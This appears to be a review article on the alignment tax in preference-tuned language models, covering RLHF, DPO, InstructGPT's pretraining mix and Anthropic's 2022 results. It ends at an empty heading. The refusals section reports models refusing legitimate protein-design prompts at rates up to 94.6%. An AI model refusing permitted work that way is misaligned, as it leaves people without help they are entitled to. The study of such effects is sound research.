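# The alignment tax in preference-tuned language models, and whether domain-informed reward models avoid it

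## What preference tuning is, and what the alignment tax means

Preference tuning is a late stage in training language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. People compare answers and pick the better one, and developers then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people picked. The tuned model usually follows instructions better. It may also do worse at tasks the tuning didn't target, such as translation or reading comprehension, and researchers call that loss the alignment tax. Sometimes scores on those tasks rise instead, which is an alignment bonus.

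Researchers measure the alignment tax against different baselines, and some use the term for other things, so a reported figure means little without the model's training history.

### From pretraining to a tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust its parameters θ to make a very large body of text as probable as possible. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, that means minimising

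$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where π_θ is the probability the model assigns. The text contains translations, arithmetic, program code and much else, and the model picks up some skill at all of it. What it does not pick up is a reason to do what a user asks. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch, and point out that developers often cannot write the user's real goal as a formula. Their example is a request for something funny.

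The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that set the pattern for much of the later work. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts.

Ranking answers is easier than writing them, so the next stage collects rankings. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Developers fit a second network to these pairs, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a prediction about which answer a person will choose:

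$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people choose the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Training the reward model means making the choices people actually made as probable as possible, so its loss is

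$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The reward model also fits human preferences only roughly. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers outside the training group, the models predicted 69.6% of those labelers' choices.

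Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against these scores. At this point the model goes by the name policy, reinforcement learning's word for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

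$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it is called the KL penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.23 from its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

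Neither term measures performance on other tasks. The average covers only the prompts D in the preference-training set, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model on those prompts and only indirectly on others. The policy could stay close on chat requests but still drift on French translation, because both use the same parameters. Ouyang and colleagues saw performance drop on translation and question answering, and added a third term, computed on pretraining text, to reduce the drop.

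In some fields, developers don't need a learned reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes training on verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking, for example, whether code compiles or a mathematical answer is correct.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is expensive, since it keeps several networks running and has the policy write new answers throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the KL-penalised problem, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

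$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible answer that nobody can compute in practice. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let h(y) be the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model:

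$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\big]$$

DPO leaves out the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, and trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of newly sampled answers. It keeps β and the reference model but does not compute a KL penalty on text the policy writes. The loss also depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, not on either probability alone. An update that makes the preferred answer half as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable therefore still lowers the loss, even though it moves probability from both answers to other text that no one ranked.

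### A formula for the tax

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, offer a definition that suits most of the experiments. Take K benchmarks that lie outside the preference data and let C(π) be the policy's mean score on them. Then

$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

A positive F is a tax and a negative F is a bonus. Whether people prefer the new answers is a separate measurement.

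Because C is a mean, F can be small while one ability suffers badly. An invented example:

| Benchmark | Reference model | Tuned policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Translation | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Arithmetic | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Mean | 70 | 68 | −2 |

F is 2 points, which sounds tolerable, and anyone who needs translations has lost 10.

Real results can be more uneven than this. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned a small model with a variant of DPO and tested it on three tasks involving company filings. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from a filing, 3.52 points at composing a structured call to a software tool, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The mean loss of about 11 points is far from all three results. Yuan also found that the scoring method could produce an apparent tax. Partway through training, extraction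 accuracy was about 62% under a strict scorer and about 99% under one that accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Ouyang and colleagues compared their tuned models with raw GPT-3, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also defines the tax relative to the pretrained model. Yuan measures it against the SFT model. In the invented example, suppose the 70 belongs to an SFT model and the pretrained model averaged 75. The tax is then 2 points against the SFT model and 7 against the pretrained model. If the pretrained model had averaged 65 instead, the same tuned policy would show a 3-point bonus against it and still a 2-point tax against the SFT model.

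A study that uses an SFT model as its baseline does not measure any capability lost during SFT, and that loss can be large. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on specialist tasks alone cut general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average. One nutrition model acknowledged 99.6% of non-food queries before its fine-tuning and 10.7% after it. SFT for a general assistant draws on much broader data and presumably causes a smaller loss.

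Both baselines are valid. Comparing the tuned model with the raw model measures the capability lost over the whole process, while comparing it with the SFT model measures only the loss from the preference stage. The SFT model is the better baseline for judging a change to the reward model, because the reward model is not used to train the policy until SFT is over.

### Wider uses of the term

The alignment tax began as a broader idea in AI safety writing. An Alignment Forum entry by markovial and Dakara defines it as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning the system removes all its performance. The EA Forum's entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing efforts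 to get developers to accept the tax from research that lowers it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) applied the term "alignment tax" to language models before InstructGPT, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used it for the effect of a prompt rather than of training. To make a model behave like a helpful assistant, they put 4,600 words of sample conversation before each request. Small models did worse on tests such as coding with this prompt, while large ones did about as well as without it. The prompt changed no parameters, so forgetting cannot explain the small models' lower scores.

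Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is a drop in capability against an unaligned baseline, and F is one measure of it. The development tax covers researchers, labelers and computing, which he roughly guessed came to 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. That delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote.

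Leike also proposes a way to express lost performance as money. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power when answering to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the figure should be 30%, because ten tasks that used to take ten answers now take thirteen. The measure is attractive because a customer can compare it with a price, and Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market. It assumes that something can pick out the best answer and that the model will produce a good one if it tries often enough.

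He allows for negative taxes too, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment work could make systems more capable overall.

More recent papers use the term in different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats "safety tax" as a synonym and defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, but experiments should determine whether the loss is inevitable. Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) defines it geometrically. It assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in a model's internal representations and capabilities to a set of others, and defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability directions. The rate is zero when the safety direction is at right angles to the capability directions and one when it lies entirely within the space they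 span. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) is about trade-offs among a model's values. The 2024 study of e-commerce review summaries, whose claim to avoid the tax is discussed later, uses the term for a loss in the reward model, not in the policy.

### Refusals, calibration and variety

Three other side effects of tuning are often also called the alignment tax, and a drop in benchmark scores does not measure any of them well.

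A model may refuse a request it could have met. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology prompts, most of them about protein design, to 19 leading models in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of the refusals were appropriate, because the prompts ranged from harmless human proteins to government-controlled toxins. Still, such a wide spread on identical prompts is weak evidence of which models can design proteins. Of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals arise somewhere in the access path and not in the model's weights. If so, they are not an effect of preference tuning on the policy, though they would look like one on a benchmark that marks refusals as wrong answers. Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, which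 is reasonable from the customer's perspective.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.1 points. By the formula for F, with the raw models as baseline, the accuracy gain counts as a bonus. The comparison combines the effects of SFT and whatever preference training followed, but *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) separates them. It attributes the poor calibration to reinforcement learning and DPO, and reports that SFT leaves confidence well calibrated.

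Tuned models also give less varied answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares the base version of Llama-3-8B with its aligned version by counting how many answers with distinct meanings each gives to the same prompt. The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the aligned model's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality. A benchmark that takes one answer per question cannot detect the loss of diversity, but Leike's conversion rule can, because a model that gives the same answer four times gains nothing from best-of-four sampling.

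### Erased and suppressed abilities

A lower score after tuning may mean that the model has lost an ability or only that it has stopped showing it. To find out which, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, suggests rewording the prompt or adding a few worked examples to it. If the old performance returns, tuning had suppressed the ability. A failure to recover it is inconclusive, because a different prompt might still work. The handbook reserves "alignment tax" for recoverable losses and calls the rest catastrophic forgetting, whereas F counts both.

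Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, describes a loss that came mostly from shorter answers. Training a model to write short, plain Korean cut its rate of unprompted risk warnings in investment guidance by about 22 percentage points. When Han set the same length for both the original and tuned models, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points for answers of 400 characters or more, and vanished at 200 or fewer. At that shorter length, the original model also left out most of the warnings. Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each of these responses, so the result needs repeating.

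Erasure can also follow suppression. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth training step, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after that step. When French returned to the training data before this degradation began, the model recovered it at once, but relearning was much harder later.

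Parallel experiments on an artificial grammar suggest why. Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, so it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Erasure comes from accumulated random jitter, so it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore makes suppression take three times as many steps and erasure nine times as many. Pulling the parameters toward their original values delayed erasure further or prevented it, without changing the early suppression.

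Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a related pattern when they taught models new facts. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then gradually declined permanently. They attribute the collapse to a shift that moves all the old facts together and later reverses, and the permanent decline to small changes that build up fact by fact. A measurement taken during the collapse would therefore overstate the permanent damage. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and leave open how reinforcement learning would change the timing.

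## InstructGPT: the first measured losses and the pretraining mix that reduced them

The models in the 2022 InstructGPT experiment are long obsolete, but later studies still follow its method of testing each stage of training on the same benchmarks. Some developers also still use a version of its remedy, which was to keep training on pretraining text during RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. All the PPO prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface. More than 96% of the data was in English. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three policies, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

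The published scores cover raw GPT-3, an SFT model, a policy trained with plain PPO, and a policy trained with PPO plus the pretraining mix. OpenAI called the last one PPO-ptx, and it is the version usually called InstructGPT. The SFT scores come from models that went through the example answers 16 times. The reference models, from which the PPO runs started, were separate SFT models that went through the answers twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Even the plain PPO policy therefore started from a model trained with some protection against forgetting.

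### The losses

Ouyang and colleagues highlight losses on four benchmarks. SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. DROP questions require counting or comparing details in a passage, such as finding which age group had the second most people. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a paragraph. The WMT 2015 test consists of French sentences to translate into English. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

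| Benchmark | Worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
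| French to English (BLEU) | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU both measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

With worked examples, plain PPO scored lower than raw GPT-3 by 18 points on SQuADv2, 13 on translation, 7.5 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. The mean loss F over these four is 10.5 points for PPO and 0.5 for PPO-ptx with worked examples, and 13.4 and 4.7 without them. These means combine different kinds of score and leave out every other benchmark. With worked examples, plain PPO also lost 14 points on WSC, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, and 9 on QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a paragraph. Some other scores rose. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, plain PPO raised accuracy without worked examples from 56.3% to 70.4%.

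The losses arose at different stages. On DROP without worked examples, the SFT model had already lost nearly 12 of the 14 points that separate GPT-3 from PPO. On translation without examples, it had lost only 2 of 15, so most of that loss seems to have occurred during the preference stage.

The tax also did not shrink steadily with size. When prompts included worked examples, the 6-billion-parameter policy lost the least from plain PPO on all four benchmarks and the 175-billion-parameter policy lost the most. On SQuADv2, the losses were about 11, 10 and 18 points from the smallest model to the largest. The comparison is rough because the team had the resources to try only two learning rates on the largest model. Still, the result contrasts with Anthropic's 2022 assistant, whose large versions gained on benchmarks without a pretraining mix.

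Answer style may explain part of the loss, but probably not most of it. A tuned model that answers a SQuADv2 question correctly in a full sentence can lose F1 points for the extra words. HellaSwag, which is scored on the probabilities a model assigns rather than the text it writes, fell least of the four benchmarks. But SQuADv2 still fell by 18 points when the model was given worked examples, which show it what form of answer to give.

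### How PPO-ptx works

PPO-ptx adds one term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. In the second part, z is a piece of text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π_θ(z) is its log-probability under the policy. This is the pretraining objective with its sign reversed, because training maximises the whole expression. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second part, and γ = 0 gives plain PPO.

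For each update, PPO computes the parameter change that would raise the reward on a batch of customer prompts. The training program then computes the change that would make a batch of pretraining text more probable, multiplies it by γ, adds it to the first change and applies the sum to the policy.

Under plain PPO, the policy can get worse at French while its reward on chat requests rises. Under PPO-ptx, getting worse at predicting French also lowers the last term of the objective, because the pretraining data contains French. Such a change therefore improves the objective only if the gain in reward is larger than the drop in that term. The term protects the ability to predict ordinary text, and it protects reading comprehension or translation only to the extent that they depend on the same knowledge. Of the four benchmarks, HellaSwag is the closest to plain text prediction, which may be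 why it was the only one on which PPO-ptx clearly beat GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated, or about two million in all. With only four per answer, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. Mixing in eight doubled the training time. Even so, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

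### Raising the KL penalty instead

Raising β, a simpler remedy that keeps the policy closer to where it started, worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ at zero and raw GPT-3 as the reference model. Even when they raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the usual value, SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. On the same model, a γ of 20 or more restored both benchmarks with little loss of reward.

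This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to answers to customer prompts. A strong penalty blocks the changes RLHF is meant to make, yet does little to preserve French performance. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a related weakness in a simplified mathematical setting with one old behaviour and one new one. Once a policy rarely produces the old behaviour, a batch of its own answers may contain no examples of it, and the penalty then does not protect it. Mixing in a small share of genuine samples of the old behaviour fixes this.

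Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared KL penalties of several strengths with mixing in earlier training data. None of the penalties matched the mixture's combination of mathematical performance and retained knowledge. The KL penalty is still useful, however, since InstructGPT's labelers gave the best ratings when its coefficient, β, was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones when it was 0 or 2.

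### The losses that remained

Without examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 by about 4.5 points on both SQuADv2 and translation, and by 12 on DROP. Adding examples closed the SQuADv2 gap and cut the DROP gap to 2 points, but the translation gap was still 3 points with 15 examples. If a loss that disappears with a better prompt counts as suppression rather than erasure, most of the DROP loss was suppression.

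Plain PPO looks worse by this test. Worked examples narrowed its SQuADv2 gap only from 21 points to 18 and its translation gap from 15 to 13. The pretraining mix seems to have preserved abilities that plain PPO damaged more deeply, though these results don't prove that plain PPO erased them.

Mixing in pretraining data slowed the losses but did not stop them. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's but later fell slightly below them.

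### What the training gained

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

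Adding the pretraining mix had little effect on labelers' preferences but reduced truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, compared with 75% for plain PPO and 69% for PPO with the mix (PPO-ptx). At 1.3 billion parameters the figures were 19%, 52% and 29%, so the mix undid most of PPO's gain at that size. Pretraining text presumably contains many of these misconceptions, and rewarding the model for predicting that text would pull it back toward them. Ouyang and colleagues accurately describe the mix as greatly reducing the regressions without compromising preference scores, but those scores do not reflect the drop in truthfulness.

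### Benchmarks and what customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues argue that public benchmarks do not reflect how customers use the models. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customer prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On customer prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both benchmark-trained models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts.

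This is good evidence that training on benchmark tasks is a poor way to please these customers, but weaker evidence about the tax, because it does not test whether customers notice when reading comprehension or translation gets worse. The usage figures suggest that few would, since answering questions from a supplied text, the category nearest to SQuADv2 and DROP, accounted for 2.6% of prompts. But the prompts came from people experimenting in the Playground, most of whom had joined through a waitlist, and OpenAI left out data from customers running the models in their own products. A business that had built a translation service on GPT-3 would hardly appear in such a sample, and plain PPO would have cut its BLEU score by a third.

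The argument is therefore about how much the loss matters, and to whom, and gives no reason to doubt that the loss occurred. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid a tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

### Whether developers still mix in old data

Several recipes from 2025 and 2026 still mix in general data, though usually not random pretraining text. The closest descendant of PPO-ptx is in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot used an auxiliary "PTX loss" during reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting, but computed it on hand-selected, high-quality samples. The objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has no such term. This is weak evidence that Moonshot dropped it, because K2's main formula also lacks the term, which appears in a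 separate paragraph.

Other developers rely on varied preference and reinforcement learning data. The preference data for Olmo 3, an open model, contains about 150,000 pairs. The breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes about 30,000 from general chat, along with mathematics and precise instruction following. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that mixing domains during reinforcement learning can prevent over-optimisation. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained one of its models on a broad mixture of checkable tasks together, partly to prevent regressions on individual tasks. Long software engineering tasks were too slow to include in the mixture, so they had a separate stage, followed by RLHF. Nvidia trained another model on domains in sequence, but its abilities still drifted. To repair this, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has the policy learn from whichever earlier checkpoint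 was best in each category.

When training targets one specialist field, adding general data is a form of replay, which means mixing old training data into new. *CapTrack* (2026) adds about 30,000 general instruction examples to domain-specific SFT and about 75,000 general preference examples to domain-specific DPO. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found, for mathematics and coding, that replay also reduces lasting losses in reasoning models.

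Studies that mix in actual pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, report mixed results. Song and colleagues trained small models on reasoning puzzles and found that adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning slightly improved general benchmark scores in most configurations but lowered puzzle accuracy in most comparisons. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. When they fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replaying general data raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. The benefit was greatest when the model had seen little of the target material in pretraining. According to the paper, developers rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning because they do not expect it to help the target task.

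## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: losses in small models, gains in large ones

In 2022, Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of its small models but raised those of its two largest. This was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's result that year, in which the largest policy lost the most from plain PPO. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) called the gains "alignment bonuses". Anthropic's models from that study are now only of historical interest, but people still cite the result as evidence that alignment need not make a large model less capable.

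The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. Those testing helpfulness picked the more helpful answer. Those testing harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model was trained to score lower. The team then used PPO to train the policies against the reward model.

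Anthropic used less protection against forgetting than OpenAI did. It had no counterpart to PPO-ptx, and its KL coefficient was 0.001, about a twentieth of InstructGPT's usual value. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The team suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Anthropic also skipped SFT on human-written answers. It instead began with context distillation, training each policy to predict text as its 52-billion-parameter model did when given a long helpful-assistant prompt.

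### Scores by model size

Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. Five are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, and three sets of science questions (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). The other two are Lambada, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions. They compared each tuned model with the raw model of the same size.

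With no worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average score for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The team put the turning point at about 10 billion. With examples in the prompt, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF, which suggests the gain came mostly from better use of existing knowledge. Without examples, a model has to work out what kind of answer the test requires, and RLHF presumably helped with that. If RLHF had taught the large models more science, the gain should also have appeared with examples in the prompt.

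TriviaQA was the only one of the seven benchmarks on which RLHF did not help the large models. It is also the only one in which the model must recall a fact without answer options to choose from. The large models may have lost some facts, or they may have phrased correct answers in ways the scoring did not accept.

Anthropic's results conflict with InstructGPT's less than they seem to, because the two teams mostly ran different tests. OpenAI reported only one of Anthropic's seven benchmarks, HellaSwag. The results do conflict there, since plain PPO lowered the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's zero-shot score by about 4 points. But OpenAI's largest losses were in translation and reading comprehension, and Anthropic did not test translation or use SQuADv2, a reading comprehension benchmark.

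The small models were also at a disadvantage unrelated to their capacity. Nearly all the human feedback concerned answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had seen little text like a small model's. Bai and colleagues mention the source of the feedback as a possible caveat to the size trend. Training was also less stable at small sizes, and the team stopped some runs early. The test format may have strengthened the trend too, because listing the answer options in the question tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

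### Coding results, and a prompt with a similar effect

Anthropic tested whether RLHF would damage a specialised skill by applying its usual RLHF, whose conversations contained almost no code, to models it had already fine-tuned on Python. It then evaluated them on HumanEval, in which a model completes a Python function from its description and a program tests the result. RLHF lowered the scores of smaller models and raised those of larger ones, though the results omit the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model scored higher than the code model without RLHF, whether each had one attempt per problem or as many as 100.

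The gains were modest, and Bai and colleagues got slightly larger ones by prompting the base code model with a few code examples. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, although a helpful model should presumably write correct code anyway.

Askell and colleagues had seen the same size pattern a year earlier, when they tested a prompt without preference training. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, a second set of Python tasks, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. On Lambada, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, but changing the test's layout affected them much more.

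Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused the small models, and the same weakness could explain part of those models' losses after RLHF a year later.

### Whether larger models forget less

Bai and colleagues explain the trend differently, arguing that larger models learn more from each fine-tuning example and suffer less catastrophic forgetting. They also argue that behaving well is "just another capability" that a large model can pick up alongside its others. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, because a benchmark average cannot separate forgetting from other causes.

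The outside evidence for the claim about forgetting was also thin. Anthropic's researchers cite a 2022 study by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, but Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that the study's models had at most about 100 million parameters. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yun Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

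Another finding in the Anthropic paper concerns how far RLHF moves a policy. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A short argument shows why. Suppose the policy has moved a small distance ε. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it begins to grow as ε². Nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward, so the reward can grow in proportion to ε itself:

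$$\Delta r \approx g\,\epsilon, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} \approx c\,\epsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{c}}\,\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here g and c are constants, so doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of RLHF involves small changes to the policy. They conjecture that training in this range concentrates the model on things it could already do, and that learning new skills would break this relationship between reward and KL divergence. This fits the large models' scores, which rose only when the prompt had no examples.

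The lines for different sizes were roughly parallel when the policies trained against the same reward model. Large policies did not get more reward for a given shift, so it seems unlikely that they kept their abilities by shifting less. The measurement covers only chat prompts, so it does not directly show how far a policy shifted on trivia or translation.

### Summarisation preferences in the reward model

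Bai and colleagues also ran an early test of adding a specialised skill to a reward model. They rewrote an existing set of human choices between summaries as conversations, then trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness data alone, on the summary data alone, and on both. Large reward models trained on both predicted people's choices on each kind of data as accurately as those trained only on that kind.

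Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to combine. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Training on both fixed this, though the two still competed somewhat. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. Summarisation seems to have been easier to add because a good summary rarely conflicts with being helpful or harmless.

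The experiment measured only the reward model's accuracy. Bai and colleagues did not train a policy with the mixed reward model to check whether it kept its other abilities, so the experiment gives no evidence about the alignment tax in the policy. The 2024 review-summary study nonetheless takes its definition of the tax from this paper. Bai and colleagues do not clearly distinguish the reward model from the policy when they write in their discussion that alignment combines with summarisation or coding "without any degradation in alignment or performance". They did test a policy for coding, but its reward model was not specialised for code.

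### The argument over a negative tax

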